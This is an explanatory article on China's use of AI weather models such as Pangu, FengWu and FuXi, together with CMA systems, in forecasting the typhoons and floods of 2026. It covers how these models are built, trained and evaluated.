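# China's use of AI models in weather and flood forecasting

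## The summer of 2026 and how a weather forecast is made

China's weather and flood services use artificial intelligence at several points between measuring the atmosphere and ordering a village to evacuate. The best-known tools are AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. They run alongside the older method, numerical weather prediction (NWP), which usually uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid. Other programs use rain forecasts to compute how deep the water in a street will be or how fast a reservoir will fill.

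Typhoon Dolphin made landfall in Zhejiang, the coastal province south of Shanghai, on 9 August 2026. Two days later, Reuters reported in *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (Hall and Yang, 2026) that AI models had run alongside conventional ones while meteorologists tracked the storm. The article named three Chinese models: Pangu, from the technology company Huawei; FengWu, from Shanghai AI Laboratory; and FuXi, from Fudan University. Researchers value these models mainly for their speed, though on some measures they also match or beat conventional systems for accuracy. They are still worse at predicting a storm's strength, and Hall and Yang expect both kinds of model to run side by side for some time. Techwind, the company that handles FengWu's industrial uses, said FengWu had predicted Dolphin's landfall five days ahead to within 30 km and 30 minutes. No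 one else in the article confirms this, and the article does not say how much weight the forecasters on duty gave to any AI model.

Four days earlier the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had published an interview with Hou Jingming, who leads a research team at Xi'an University of Technology. Sun (2026), in *Climate Gambit*, called the team's flood model, GAST, a "super brain" that can simulate a flood over more than 3 million computational units within 30 seconds. GAST relies on a rainfall forecast from another source, and its results can be no better than that forecast. The article gives dates and results only for real floods in 2022, so it is not evidence of how the model performed in the summer of 2026.

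### The weather behind the reports

China's flood season usually runs from June to August and peaks in July, but between 15 and 19 May 2026 a band of slow-moving thunderstorms some 1,000 km long lay across the south and centre of the country. *Early summer floods in China* (2026), by JBA Risk Management, a company that maps floods for insurers and others, reports at least 22 deaths and 24,000 evacuations in three provinces. Shimen county in Hunan had 339.2 mm of rain in 24 hours. Across the country, 146 rivers were under flood warnings, about 50% more than the recent average for the time of year.

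Typhoon Maysak, the first of the year to land in China, reached Guangxi in the far south in early July. The storm was weak and very slow, staying over Guangxi for 25 hours at tropical-storm strength or above, according to a national forecaster quoted in 半岛网's *耐力型台风“白海豚”步步逼近，为何难精准预判路径、强度？* (2026), a Chinese news site's explainer on why typhoons are hard to forecast. More than 600 mm of rain fell in places in and around four Guangxi cities, and water ran over or broke through the dams of several small and medium reservoirs, according to the Ministry of Emergency Management's (应急管理部) review of the month, *7月各种自然灾害共造成全国1672.9万人次受灾，死亡失踪318人* (2026).

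The reported death toll from Typhoon Maysak rose for weeks. On 9 July, Global Times reported 39 deaths in Guangxi (*Guangxi death toll from Typhoon Maysak rises to 39*, 2026). On 21 August, Xinhua reported 159 dead and 10 missing in two Guangxi cities, Nanning and Guigang (*Typhoon-triggered flooding leaves 159 dead, 10 missing in south China's Guangxi*, 2026). The failure of two reservoirs, Liulan and Yunbiao, caused 107 of those 159 deaths.

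Bavi followed within days, coming ashore at Yuhuan in Zhejiang at about 11:20 pm on 11 July (Li, *Typhoon Bavi lands on China's east coast amid safety precautions*, 2026). According to the ministry, its circulation was twice the usual size, and no stronger typhoon had landed in Zhejiang in July since 1949. *Typhoon Bavi batters east China, Taiwan reports 134 injured* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that nearly 2 million people were evacuated, while *Typhoon batters eastern China with almost 3m people evacuated* (The Irish Times, 2026), published the same day, puts the figure at almost 3 million and adds that officials had reported no deaths. Some of Bavi's worst rain fell far from its centre. While the storm was still about 1,000 km from the mainland, its outer winds carried moisture north into cold air, and six national weather stations in Hebei and Liaoning broke their daily rainfall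 records.

Rainfall in July averaged 123.0 mm across China, which is close to normal. But 477 rivers in 28 provinces rose above their warning levels because repeated storms dropped extreme amounts of rain on the same areas. Even an accurate forecast of the national total would not have helped people in Nanning.

Typhoon Dolphin formed on 27 July near longitude 177° east, almost at the date line, and travelled more than 6,000 km before it reached China. No typhoon on record had formed so far east and then made landfall in China. Dolphin struck Yuhuan, in Zhejiang province, at about 5:30 pm on 9 August with sustained winds of 42 metres per second (about 150 km/h), according to Xinhua's *Typhoon Dolphin lands in Zhejiang on China's eastern coast* (2026), and made a second landfall in the province the same evening. Ara's *Typhoon Dolphin leaves more than 1.6 million evacuated and record rains*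 (2026) gives the highest evacuation figure, more than 1.6 million people; other outlets reported more than a million.

The rainfall records come from an assessment that Zhejiang's provincial observatory issued on 11 August, which 温 (2026) reports in *6000公里远洋奔袭！专家揭秘*, an article in China's National Business Daily. Rainfall averaged 215 mm across the region, the highest average for any typhoon to land in Zhejiang since 1949, and the wettest station recorded nearly 970 mm. Dolphin's remains then moved inland, met cold air and brought a new belt of heavy rain to the north. Su Fei, a senior engineer at the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather service, warned of more than 400 mm in places there.

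Dolphin cost 28.26 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) and affected 8.8 million people, according to Reuters' *China says Typhoon Dolphin leads August's $5.38 billion losses from natural disasters* (2026). All of July's typhoons together cost 33.73 billion yuan, and Bland (2026), of the Asia Society, puts climate-related losses for the first half of the year at 42.14 billion. The ministry counted 595 people dead or missing in August, but a mudslide and flood on the Tibetan border with Nepal apparently accounts for 562 of them. That would leave 33 for all the month's other disasters, including Dolphin. Maysak, a much weaker storm, killed several times as many.

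Reuters also calls Dolphin the strongest typhoon to hit China in 2026. In its July review, the ministry had said the same of Noul, which hit Guangdong that month. Both made landfall in China's "severe typhoon" class, so they probably differed little in strength.

### From measurements to a forecast

Every forecast begins with observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys, radars and satellites. Coverage is very uneven. Instruments are dense over eastern China, but satellites provide nearly all the observations over the part of the Pacific where Dolphin formed. Satellites measure radiation, and forecasters must work out temperature and humidity from it.

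Observations alone therefore leave gaps, and every measurement has some error. Forecasters fill the gaps with a short earlier forecast, usually a few hours old, and correct it wherever there are measurements. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. For example, suppose the earlier forecast for a point in the East China Sea is an air pressure of 1,002 hectopascals, with a typical error of 1, and a ship there measures 1,000, with a typical error of 0.5. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each number by the inverse square of its error. The ship's measurement therefore gets four times the weight of the forecast, and the combined estimate is 1,000.4. Its typical error is about 0.45, slightly smaller than the ship's. A weather centre does this for many millions of values at once, and also has to decide how far each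 correction should spread to surrounding places.

NWP takes over from there. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, around 10 km wide in the finest global models, and holds a wind, temperature, pressure and humidity for each. The laws of motion, heat and moisture give the rate at which each value is changing. The program then repeats one operation over and over:

new state = present state + (time step × rate of change)

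A ten-day forecast with a time step of several minutes takes a thousand steps or more for every box on the globe, so it needs a supercomputer. Much important weather is also smaller than a box. A thundercloud may be 5 km across, so the model cannot compute it from the laws of motion and instead estimates its average effect with a formula. These formulas are a large source of error in rain forecasts.

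An AI weather model replaces the repeated calculation with a trained network that can cover several hours in one step. The network is trained mostly on reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather over decades produced by an NWP system, though Reuters describes the training material as archives of historical observations. AI models also usually start from the same kind of analysis as conventional models, so if that analysis has a typhoon in the wrong place, both start with the same error.

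### Why small errors grow

A forecast's lead time is the time between when the forecast starts and the moment it predicts. Accuracy falls as lead time grows, and better computers cannot eliminate this. In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation with numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged until the two had nothing in common.

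While an error is small, it grows roughly like this:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here e₀ is the error in the analysis, t the lead time and T the time the error takes to double. For large weather systems T is about two days, so after ten days the error has doubled five times and is 32 times its original size. Halving the error in the analysis might take years of work and a new generation of satellites, but would add only two days of lead time. For a single thunderstorm the error doubles in about an hour, so forecasters can't predict exactly where it will be tomorrow.

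Forecasters cannot remove the error, so they try to measure its effect. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, or from slightly different models. If 30 runs out of 50 bring a typhoon ashore in Zhejiang, a forecaster can put the chance at about 60 per cent, provided that such percentages have matched how often the events happened in the past. Tracks that stay close together suggest a dependable forecast, while widely spread tracks are a reason to prepare several provinces at once. Conventional ensembles need a lot of computing, because 50 runs take 50 times as much as one, so the lower computing needs of AI models may matter more for ensembles than for single forecasts.

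To predict rain over the next few hours, forecasters use nowcasting, which tracks rain that is already falling, mainly with radar and satellite images, and projects its movement and growth. A global model is less helpful at this range because forecasters must wait for observations to arrive and the run to finish. Short-range forecasts are needed for events like the one on 26 July, when a short burst of heavy rain upstream of a gully in Weiyuan county, in the north-western province of Gansu, set off a flash flood that killed 25 people.

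### What steers a typhoon

A typhoon moves largely with the air around it. In summer, the main influence on its path over the western Pacific is the subtropical high, a belt of high pressure with winds that blow clockwise around it. Along the high's southern edge, the winds blow from the east and carry typhoons towards Asia. At its western end they turn north, and a storm that gets there tends to curve away towards Korea or Japan. Where a typhoon lands therefore depends heavily on how far west the high extends on the day the storm arrives, and on whether the high has a gap.

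The high held for Dolphin. Su Fei told 温 that a journey of that length needs an exceptionally strong high that stays unbroken the whole way. Forecasting is harder when the high, the monsoon and the winds aloft push in different directions. Zhao Wei, who heads the typhoon centre at the CMA's National Meteorological Center, said in 半岛网 that a typhoon can then turn suddenly, slow down or stall. Even so, errors in forecasting a typhoon's position 24 hours ahead have fallen from over 100 km to tens of kilometres.

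Small errors in a forecast still add up over several days. Dolphin was moving at 15 to 20 km/h as it neared the coast. At 20 km/h a storm covers 2,400 km in five days, and a three-degree error in the forecast heading puts the predicted centre about 125 km from the actual one. If the storm travels a tenth slower than forecast, it arrives half a day late.

Steering explains little about a storm's intensity, or strength. Intensity depends on the warmth of the sea, dry air drawn into the circulation, winds that change with height and pull the storm apart, and the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, which may be only a few grid boxes wide. Zhao said forecasters had long lacked effective ways to predict when a typhoon will strengthen rapidly.

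### From the atmosphere to the decision

The track comes first in a typhoon forecast because much of the rest of the forecast depends on it. Forecasters read the position of the storm's centre and its strength at each lead time from the forecast state of the atmosphere. The rain depends on the track, but also on the storm's speed, the mountains in its way and any cold air it meets. Bavi's rain in Hebei shows how much rainfall can differ from what the track alone would suggest. An error of 50 km hardly changes the average rainfall for a province, but it can put the heaviest rain in a different river basin.

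Flood models combine that rain with the shape of the ground, the drains, the river levels and how wet the soil already is, all of which the weather models leave out. They predict the depth and speed of the water, street by street if the data are good enough. Officials then have to act on these predictions while they are still uncertain. Some decisions are easy to reverse, such as stopping ships. *Record-setting Typhoon Dolphin sweeps northward, triggering alerts across eastern and central China* (Du, 2026) reports that during Dolphin the authorities stopped all vessels on the Nanjing section of the Yangtze, and more than 1,000 ships took shelter. Releasing water from a reservoir is harder to reverse. If operators open the gates early and the rain falls elsewhere, they lose water that farms and cities may need, and may flood fields downstream for nothing. If they wait and the rain arrives,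 the reservoir may have no room left for it.

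## How Pangu, FengWu and FuXi compute a forecast

Pangu, FengWu and FuXi each consist of one or more neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developers set these numbers by fitting the formula to about four decades of past weather.

The three models came out between November 2022 and June 2023. They are old for this field, but researchers still run them, and later versions keep much of their design.

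### One step, repeated

All three models use a grid with a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, or about 28 km at the equator. It has 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe. In the version that Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, Pangu holds 69 fields, a field being one quantity mapped over the whole grid. Five quantities describe the air at each of 13 pressure levels, from near the ground to about 20 km up: temperature, humidity, eastward wind, northward wind and geopotential, which measures how high above sea level the air has that pressure. The other four fields are the temperature two metres above the ground, the two wind components at ten metres and the pressure at sea level. One state of the atmosphere is therefore

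721 × 1,440 × 69 = 71,638,560 numbers

or about 72 million. The first FengWu used 37 pressure levels and 189 fields, which makes about 196 million numbers. FuXi has 70 fields, the extra one being the rain that fell in the past six hours, and needs two states six hours apart as its input. Pangu and the first FengWu do not compute rain at all, so a flood forecaster has to get it from somewhere else.

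A forecast begins with one run of the network:

X̂(t + Δ) = f(X(t); θ)

Here X(t) is the state at time t, f is the network, θ stands for its parameters and Δ is the length of the step, which is six hours in FengWu and FuXi. The hat on X̂ marks a forecast. To get further ahead, the program feeds the result back in:

X̂(t + 2Δ) = f(X̂(t + Δ); θ)

If the starting state is for 8 am on Monday, the first run gives the state for 2 pm and the second gives the state for 8 pm. Forty runs cover ten days. FuXi works the same way, except that each run uses the latest two states.

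From the second run on, the network works from its own output, including any errors in it. An NWP model has the same problem, but its equations keep the result close to what is physically possible. A network has no such constraint, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) warn in *FuXi* that over many steps its errors can grow until the values are unrealistic. The three models differ largely in how their developers tried to slow that growth.

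### Learning from past weather

The training data for all three models is ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid of about 31 km. The developers used data from 1979 onward, roughly when regular satellite coverage of the globe began. Bi and colleagues trained Pangu on every hour up to the end of 2017, a total of 341,880 states. The FengWu and FuXi teams used one state every six hours and stopped at 2015. All three teams held out 2018 for testing.

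A training example is a pair of states, such as noon and 6 pm on the same day in July 1998. The program runs the network on the noon state and compares the result with what ERA5 gives for 6 pm. A single number, the loss, measures the difference. FuXi's loss is

L = (1 / (C × H × W)) × Σ a(i) × |X̂(c,i,j) − X(c,i,j)|

where the sum runs over all C fields, H rows and W columns, and a(i) is a weight for the latitude of row i. Without the weight, the poles would count for far too much, because the columns of the grid converge there. A grid cell at 60° north has half the area of one at the equator, so it should get about half the weight. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. In FuXi's first stage of training it did this 40,000 times, with eight examples each time.

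Anything the network learns about pressure gradients or the Earth's rotation comes from ERA5, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with its own physical model. AI weather models therefore get much of their physics indirectly from that model, along with ERA5's errors.

### Pangu: height as a dimension, and four step lengths

Pangu's network is a transformer, a design first widely used in language software. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and computes, from the input itself, how strongly each piece should influence the others. Doing this for every pair of the 72 million numbers in Pangu's input would take far too much computation. Pangu therefore groups the upper-air data into blocks two levels deep and one degree wide, and does much the same with the surface data, which leaves about 520,000 blocks. It compares blocks only within windows of 12 degrees of longitude by 6 of latitude.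 The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next so that information can cross their edges.

FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, treated the atmosphere as a flat image with many channels. Bi and colleagues made height a separate dimension, so that a window includes neighbouring levels as well as neighbouring places. They also had the network adjust separately for different latitudes and heights, because air near the equator behaves differently from air over Siberia. East–west position needs no such adjustment, since the grid spacing is constant along each line of latitude.

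Pangu's other innovation concerns time. Each run adds some error, so Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the program always uses the longest step that still fits. A forecast for 56 hours ahead needs

24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 56

or five runs, where the one-hour network alone would need 56. A seven-day forecast takes seven runs instead of 168.

The drawback is that forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from quite different calculations. The forecast for hour 24 takes a single run, but the one for hour 23 takes six (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 hours). The two may be inconsistent, so a storm could appear to jump between them. Bi and colleagues list this among Pangu's limitations.

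### FengWu: separate encoders, learned weights and a replay buffer

Pangu feeds all its fields into the network together. *FengWu* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the data into six groups: the surface, geopotential, humidity, temperature and the two wind components. Each group has its own encoder, a smaller network that condenses it. A transformer then combines the six results, and six separate decoders turn the combination into forecasts.

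A second problem is how much each field should count in the loss. Humidity is harder to predict than geopotential, and if the weights are badly chosen, the training will improve one at the expense of the other. Bi and colleagues set Pangu's weights by hand after an early trial run, giving geopotential 3.00 and humidity 0.60. FengWu works out its own. For every number it forecasts, it gives both a best estimate μ and an expected error σ, and the loss (leaving out a constant) is

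ln σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

where x is the true value. Suppose the actual error is 2. With σ = 1 the loss is 2.0, with σ = 2 it is about 1.2 and with σ = 4 about 1.5. The loss is lowest when the expected error matches the real one. A field that is hard to predict ends up with a large σ, and the division by σ² then reduces its influence on the training. The weights can differ from place to place as well as from field to field.

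FengWu's third feature addresses the errors that build up over many steps. In ordinary training every step starts from an ERA5 state, but in a real forecast only the first step does. GraphCast, Google's AI weather model, deals with this by running up to 12 steps in a row during training, which uses a lot of memory because the computer must keep the intermediate results of every step. FengWu instead saves some of its forecasts in a replay buffer and later uses them as training inputs. A six-hour forecast from the buffer becomes the input for a 12-hour forecast, which is then saved in the buffer too. The network therefore trains on inputs from many steps into a forecast while computing only one step at a time. When Chen and colleagues removed the buffer, FengWu's longer forecasts became clearly worse.

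### FuXi: three networks in a row

Training a network over many steps improves its forecasts for later days but makes the early ones worse, so FuXi uses three networks instead of one. Its developers first trained a base network on single six-hour steps, then tuned a copy of it, FuXi-Short, for days 0 to 5. Starting from FuXi-Short, they trained FuXi-Medium for days 5 to 10, and starting from FuXi-Medium, they trained FuXi-Long for days 10 to 15.

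Each network makes 20 steps and passes its last states to the next one. FuXi-Medium therefore starts from FuXi-Short's output rather than a clean analysis. To train it for this, the team ran FuXi-Short over six years of past weather and used the results, saved on disk, as training data. Because all three networks use six-hour steps, FuXi avoids the mismatch between neighbouring hours that Pangu can have.

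### How the developers measured accuracy

Two scores appear in nearly every paper on the subject. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the error, with large errors counting extra:

RMSE = √[ (1 / (H × W)) × Σ a(i) × (X̂(i,j) − X(i,j))² ]

If the temperature forecast is wrong by 1, 1 and 4 degrees at three equally weighted points, the average error is 2 degrees but the RMSE is about 2.4. Researchers most often quote the error for the Z500 field, the geopotential at 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. Maps of Z500 show the large highs and lows that steer the weather, including the subtropical high, whose edge Chinese forecasters usually draw along the 5,880-metre contour. Papers give Z500 errors in m²/s², and dividing by 9.8 converts them to metres of height.

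Anomaly correlation (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. Let f be the forecast minus the long-term average for that place and time of year, and o the actual value minus the same average. Then

ACC = Σ a·f·o / √( Σ a·f² × Σ a·o² )

A perfect forecast has an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1, and one with no relation to what happened scores about 0. By convention, meteorologists call a forecast skilful if its ACC is above 0.6, and a model's "skilful days" are the lead time at which its ACC drops below 0.6. However, a forecast that has every high and low in the right place but only half as strong as in reality still scores 1.

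### The tests on 2018

Bi and colleagues compared Pangu with ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System, over lead times of up to seven days. Pangu had a lower RMSE and a higher ACC for every variable they tested. Its five-day RMSE for Z500 was 296.7, against 333.7 for the European model, equivalent to errors of about 30 and 34 metres. Across variables, Pangu's errors were typically 10% lower, a gain of 10 to 15 hours of lead time, so its five-day forecast was about as accurate as the European model's four-and-a-half-day forecast. For humidity, the gain was more than a day. The upper-air results exclude December because of a server fault at ECMWF.

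GraphCast soon became more accurate than Pangu. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports lower errors than Pangu's in 250 of 252 comparisons. In the first few days, GraphCast's errors near the surface were 10 to 20% lower.

FengWu's developers therefore compared their model with GraphCast. FengWu did better on 80% of 880 targets, each of which is one field at one lead time. At ten days its Z500 error was 651, about 11% lower than GraphCast's 733, and its forecasts stayed skilful for 10.75 days. Hall and Yang repeat the 80% figure as a share of "weather variables", which makes it sound broader than it is, because each variable is counted once for every lead time. The two models were about level for the first five days on everything except temperature near the ground, and FengWu's lead came mostly in the last five. Better forecasts for those later days are useful, but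 decisions on evacuations usually depend on forecasts for the next day or two.

The FuXi team compared its model with GraphCast, the European high-resolution forecast and the average of the European ensemble. FuXi matched GraphCast for seven days and was better after that. It stayed skilful for 10.5 days on Z500, compared with 9.25 for the European high-resolution forecast, and for 14.5 days on temperature near the ground, compared with 10. It was slightly better than the ensemble average until day nine and slightly worse afterwards.

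Skilful days are hard to compare across papers. FengWu and FuXi have almost equal figures for Z500, but for temperature near the ground FengWu's figure is 11.5 days and FuXi's is 14.5. Part of that gap may come from differences in the long-term average that each team subtracted. Chen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory warn that using an hourly average instead of a daily one can change the score considerably.

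It is better to compare models in a single table made by someone else. *Learning to Advect* (2026), a paper on a newer AI weather model, scores several older ones on the weather of 2020. Its anomaly correlations for Z500 are:

| Model | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.645 |
| GraphCast | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.573 |
| Pangu | 0.986 | 0.934 | 0.539 |
| European high-resolution forecast | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.514 |
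| GenCast (a single forecast) | 0.979 | 0.906 | 0.475 |

At three days the top four are nearly equal. At ten days FuXi is well ahead and is the only one still above 0.6. This agrees with its developers' result for 2018. The comparison does not include FengWu.

### Were the comparisons fair?

In the 2018 tests, the AI models started from ERA5, while the European model started from the analysis available at the time. ERA5 is the better starting point because ECMWF finishes it days later, after late satellite data have arrived. The ERA5 state for noon also uses observations made up to nine hours afterwards, which a forecaster working at noon could not have. The FengWu team acknowledge that this gives AI models an advantage over the European model, though comparisons between two AI models remain fair.

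A smaller, opposite bias favors the European model at short lead times. Researchers usually score that model against its own later analyses and the AI models against ERA5. A forecast has almost no error in the first hours when it starts from an analysis and is compared with later analyses from the same series.

Forecasters on duty cannot start a model from ERA5, so they need to know how it performs from a real-time analysis. WeatherBench 2, a public collection of forecasts for comparing models, includes Pangu runs started from ERA5 and from real-time analyses, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses both. Google gave the operational version of GraphCast extra training on ECMWF's real-time analyses from 2016 to 2021.

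The European model has also changed since 2018. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, upgrades at the end of 2024 brought the largest improvement in its forecasts in more than a decade. A 10% lead over the 2018 version would therefore be smaller against today's model. It is still impressive that Pangu matched the European high-resolution forecast, which is far more detailed, with a grid of about 9 km and 137 levels.

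### Why long forecasts become smooth

When Bi and colleagues mapped three-day forecasts, Pangu's contours were visibly smoother than the European model's because of how Pangu was trained. Suppose a typhoon is equally likely to be at A or B in a week, and the air pressure is 960 hectopascals at its centre and 1,000 elsewhere. A forecast that picks A is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 at both places the other half, so its mean squared error is half of 40², or 800. A forecast of 980 at both places is always wrong by 20, so its mean squared error is only 400. Training that minimises squared error will therefore produce a forecast of two weak storms, even though there will be only one, strong storm.

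GraphCast minimises squared error, and FengWu's loss also contains a squared error. Pangu and FuXi minimise absolute error, which makes the best forecast the median rather than the mean, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the typhoon is equally likely to be in any of three places, each place has a two-in-three chance of a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals, so the median is 1,000 everywhere and the forecast shows no typhoon.

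The smoothing hardly matters for a six-hour step, because the weather has little time to change unexpectedly. It becomes strong when developers train a network over several days' worth of steps, and it probably also explains why such training makes the early forecasts worse. Bi and colleagues found that Pangu underestimates extreme values, and does so more as lead time grows. The European model also underestimates them, but less than Pangu does at long range.

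Smooth forecasts get better RMSE scores for the same reason that training produces them, and ACC does little to penalise them. Some of the AI models' lead at ten days therefore comes from the smoothness of their forecasts. GenCast's place at the bottom of the table fits this explanation, because this model, also from Google, produces many different, detailed forecasts, each of which describes one particular outcome, as the European high-resolution forecast does. FuXi's near-tie with the average of the European ensemble fits too, since that average is itself a blend of about 50 forecasts.

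The scores still have some value, because a smooth map can put the subtropical high in the right place, and a typhoon's track depends mostly on where that high is. A smooth map is much less useful for estimating the typhoon's strongest wind or lowest pressure.

### What a forecast costs

Training is slow and happens once. Each of Pangu's four networks took about 16 days on 192 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for a total of roughly 12,300 processor-days. FengWu took 17 days on 32 processors, or 544 processor-days. FuXi took about 58 processor-days, counting the base network and all three tuned ones. Pangu's processors were an older type with well under half the rated speed, but Pangu took longer than FuXi mainly because it processed more examples. Each Pangu network was trained on its 341,880 states a hundred times, while FuXi's base network was trained on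 54,020 about six times.

Once trained, the models need little computation to produce a forecast. One run of Pangu takes 1.4 seconds on a single processor, so daily maps for the next ten days take 14 seconds. FengWu produces ten days of six-hourly forecasts in under 30 seconds. The European model needs hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes. In *weather no bother* (2025), an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Ouyang Wanli, one of FengWu's developers, described the difference as one GPU against 10,000 ordinary processors.

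The FengWu team also estimated that a ten-day FengWu forecast uses about 12 kilojoules of energy, while a single ten-day forecast from the European ensemble uses about 26.6 megajoules, some 2,000 times as much. If FengWu's 32 processors each drew 0.4 kilowatts during the 17 days of training, they used as much energy as about 700 of those European forecasts. An ensemble of 51 forecasts run twice a day produces that many in a week, so replacing it with FengWu would save the energy used in training in about a week.

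The comparison omits the resources needed to produce the analysis. If ECMWF stopped running its physical model, FengWu would have one fewer source of starting states and no new ERA5 data to train on.

### The versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2023 networks. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (September 2026) tests Pangu's six-hour network and the released operational version of FengWu. Running Pangu on the six-hour network alone loses the advantage of the 24-hour step but keeps the forecasts evenly spaced. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses FuXi, starting from ERA5.

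FengWu has changed the most. *The operational medium-range deterministic weather forecasting can be extended* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the journal version, which uses 13 pressure levels, like Pangu and FuXi, down from 37. This version keeps the replay buffer and the separate treatment of variables. The paper reports that FengWu outperforms Pangu, GraphCast and the European high-resolution forecast. With 13 levels, FengWu needs much less data to start a forecast, which makes it easier to run every day.

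Shanghai AI Laboratory has also built FengWu-GHR, a version of FengWu with a finer grid of 9 km. *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reports a skilful range of 11 days for it, only a quarter of a day longer than the original's. The finer grid's value must therefore be mainly in local detail, which Z500 scores barely reflect.

Another extension, FengWu-W2S, forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It beats conventional models and other AI models at that range, but *FengWu-W2S* (2024) reports negative skill in weeks five and six over several regions, including coastal East Asia. Negative skill means that the forecast is less accurate than the long-term average.

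The versions that forecasters on duty use are harder to establish. The *FengWu* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists the Hong Kong Observatory among the organisations that use FengWu for operational forecasting. The Observatory cites the Pangu and FuXi papers in the notes to its online weather maps. Techwind gave no version number with its claim about Typhoon Dolphin, so the claim cannot be matched to any of the published test results.

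### Starting from observations

The FuXi team described their model's dependence on a conventional analysis as a limitation, and some of them later tried to remove it. In *FuXi Weather*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined FuXi with a second network that produces the analysis. Every six hours, this network corrects the previous FuXi forecast using satellite data from an eight-hour window. The data come from five microwave instruments on three satellites (one Chinese, one European and one American) and from navigation signals that bend as they pass through the atmosphere. FuXi then forecasts the next ten days from the corrected state.

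Sun and colleagues ran FuXi Weather from July 2023 to June 2024, starting it from a state of all zeros and never giving it a conventional analysis. Its forecasts were less accurate than those of the European high-resolution model at short lead times, but became more accurate after two to three days for humidity and after nearly eight days for Z500. Its Z500 forecasts stayed skilful for 9.5 days, compared with 9.25 for the European model. Of 15 variables, its skilful range was longer for seven and the same for six.

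The earlier forecast was essential, as it is in a conventional analysis. When the researchers trained a version that made its analysis from satellite data alone, the skilful range for Z500 fell to 8.25 days, and errors rose sharply whenever some satellite data were missing.

The results varied greatly by region. In central Africa, which has few weather stations, FuXi Weather stayed skilful for all ten days on the three variables that Sun and colleagues examined, while the European model did so for only about two. FuXi Weather also did better than the European model over the tropical oceans. It was less competitive where surface observations are dense, because it does not use them. FuXi Weather could help China forecast typhoons while they are far out over the Pacific, but it does not use the country's dense network of stations and balloons, and its analysis is weakest in the lowest part of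 the atmosphere, where most of the moisture for heavy rain is.

FuXi Weather also depends on physical models. Sun and colleagues trained both of its networks to match ERA5. The system now makes its own analyses and no longer needs a conventional one every six hours, but it could not have learned to do this without the decades of conventional analyses in ERA5.

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* describes Aardvark Weather, which also produces a ten-day forecast from observations, using a chain of ten networks that each add one day. Sun and colleagues judged it less accurate than the European model. China's national weather service has a similar system, Fengyuan. Liang, Li and colleagues report in *FengYuan* that it beats the European model throughout the ten days, but that its accuracy declines after day five in regions where the weather is most active.

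## The weather service's own models, at home and abroad

Pangu, FengWu and FuXi came from a company, a laboratory and a university respectively. The CMA, which has to issue the forecasts, has released a family of six AI models of its own since 2024. Their names all begin with *feng*, the Chinese word for wind, as does that of China's Fengyun weather satellites. FengWu, despite its name, is not one of them.

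### Six models, from the next hour to the next season

| Model | What it does | Main builders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenglei | Forecasts storms in the next few hours | Tsinghua University and the National Meteorological Center | Released June 2024, in use by April 2025 |
| Fengqing | Forecasts global weather up to about ten days ahead | Tsinghua University and the CMA | Released June 2024, in use by April 2025 |
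| Fengshun | Forecasts weeks to seasons ahead | The CMA, probably with Fudan University | Released June 2024, in use by April 2025 |
| Fengyu | Forecasts space weather | A consortium around the National Center for Space Weather | Presented in 2025 |
| Fengyuan | Forecasts global weather directly from observations | Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences and the Xiong'an institute | Released December 2025 for research |
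| Fenghe | Answers questions about the weather | The CMA's public service centre, the Xiong'an institute and the company Z.AI | Released October 2025, approved for operations September 2026 |

Fenglei, Fengqing and Fengshun came out together on 18 June 2024 and cover all forecast ranges up to 60 days ahead, according to the National Center for Space Weather (2025). 吴 and 谷, reporters for the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in April 2025 that all three were in operational use and that the CMA had trained them on domestic data. The models may therefore rely less on the European reanalysis ERA5 than Pangu, FengWu and FuXi do.

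Fenglei is the operational name of NowcastNet, a network that predicts rain from radar images. In *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值*, 毕 and 代 (2025) credit it with extending forecasts of severe storms from one hour to three. 代 works at the National Meteorological Center, which helped build Fenglei. GMT8 Press' *China Meteorological Administration* (2026) says Fenglei is good at predicting short bursts of intense rain, but gives no score.

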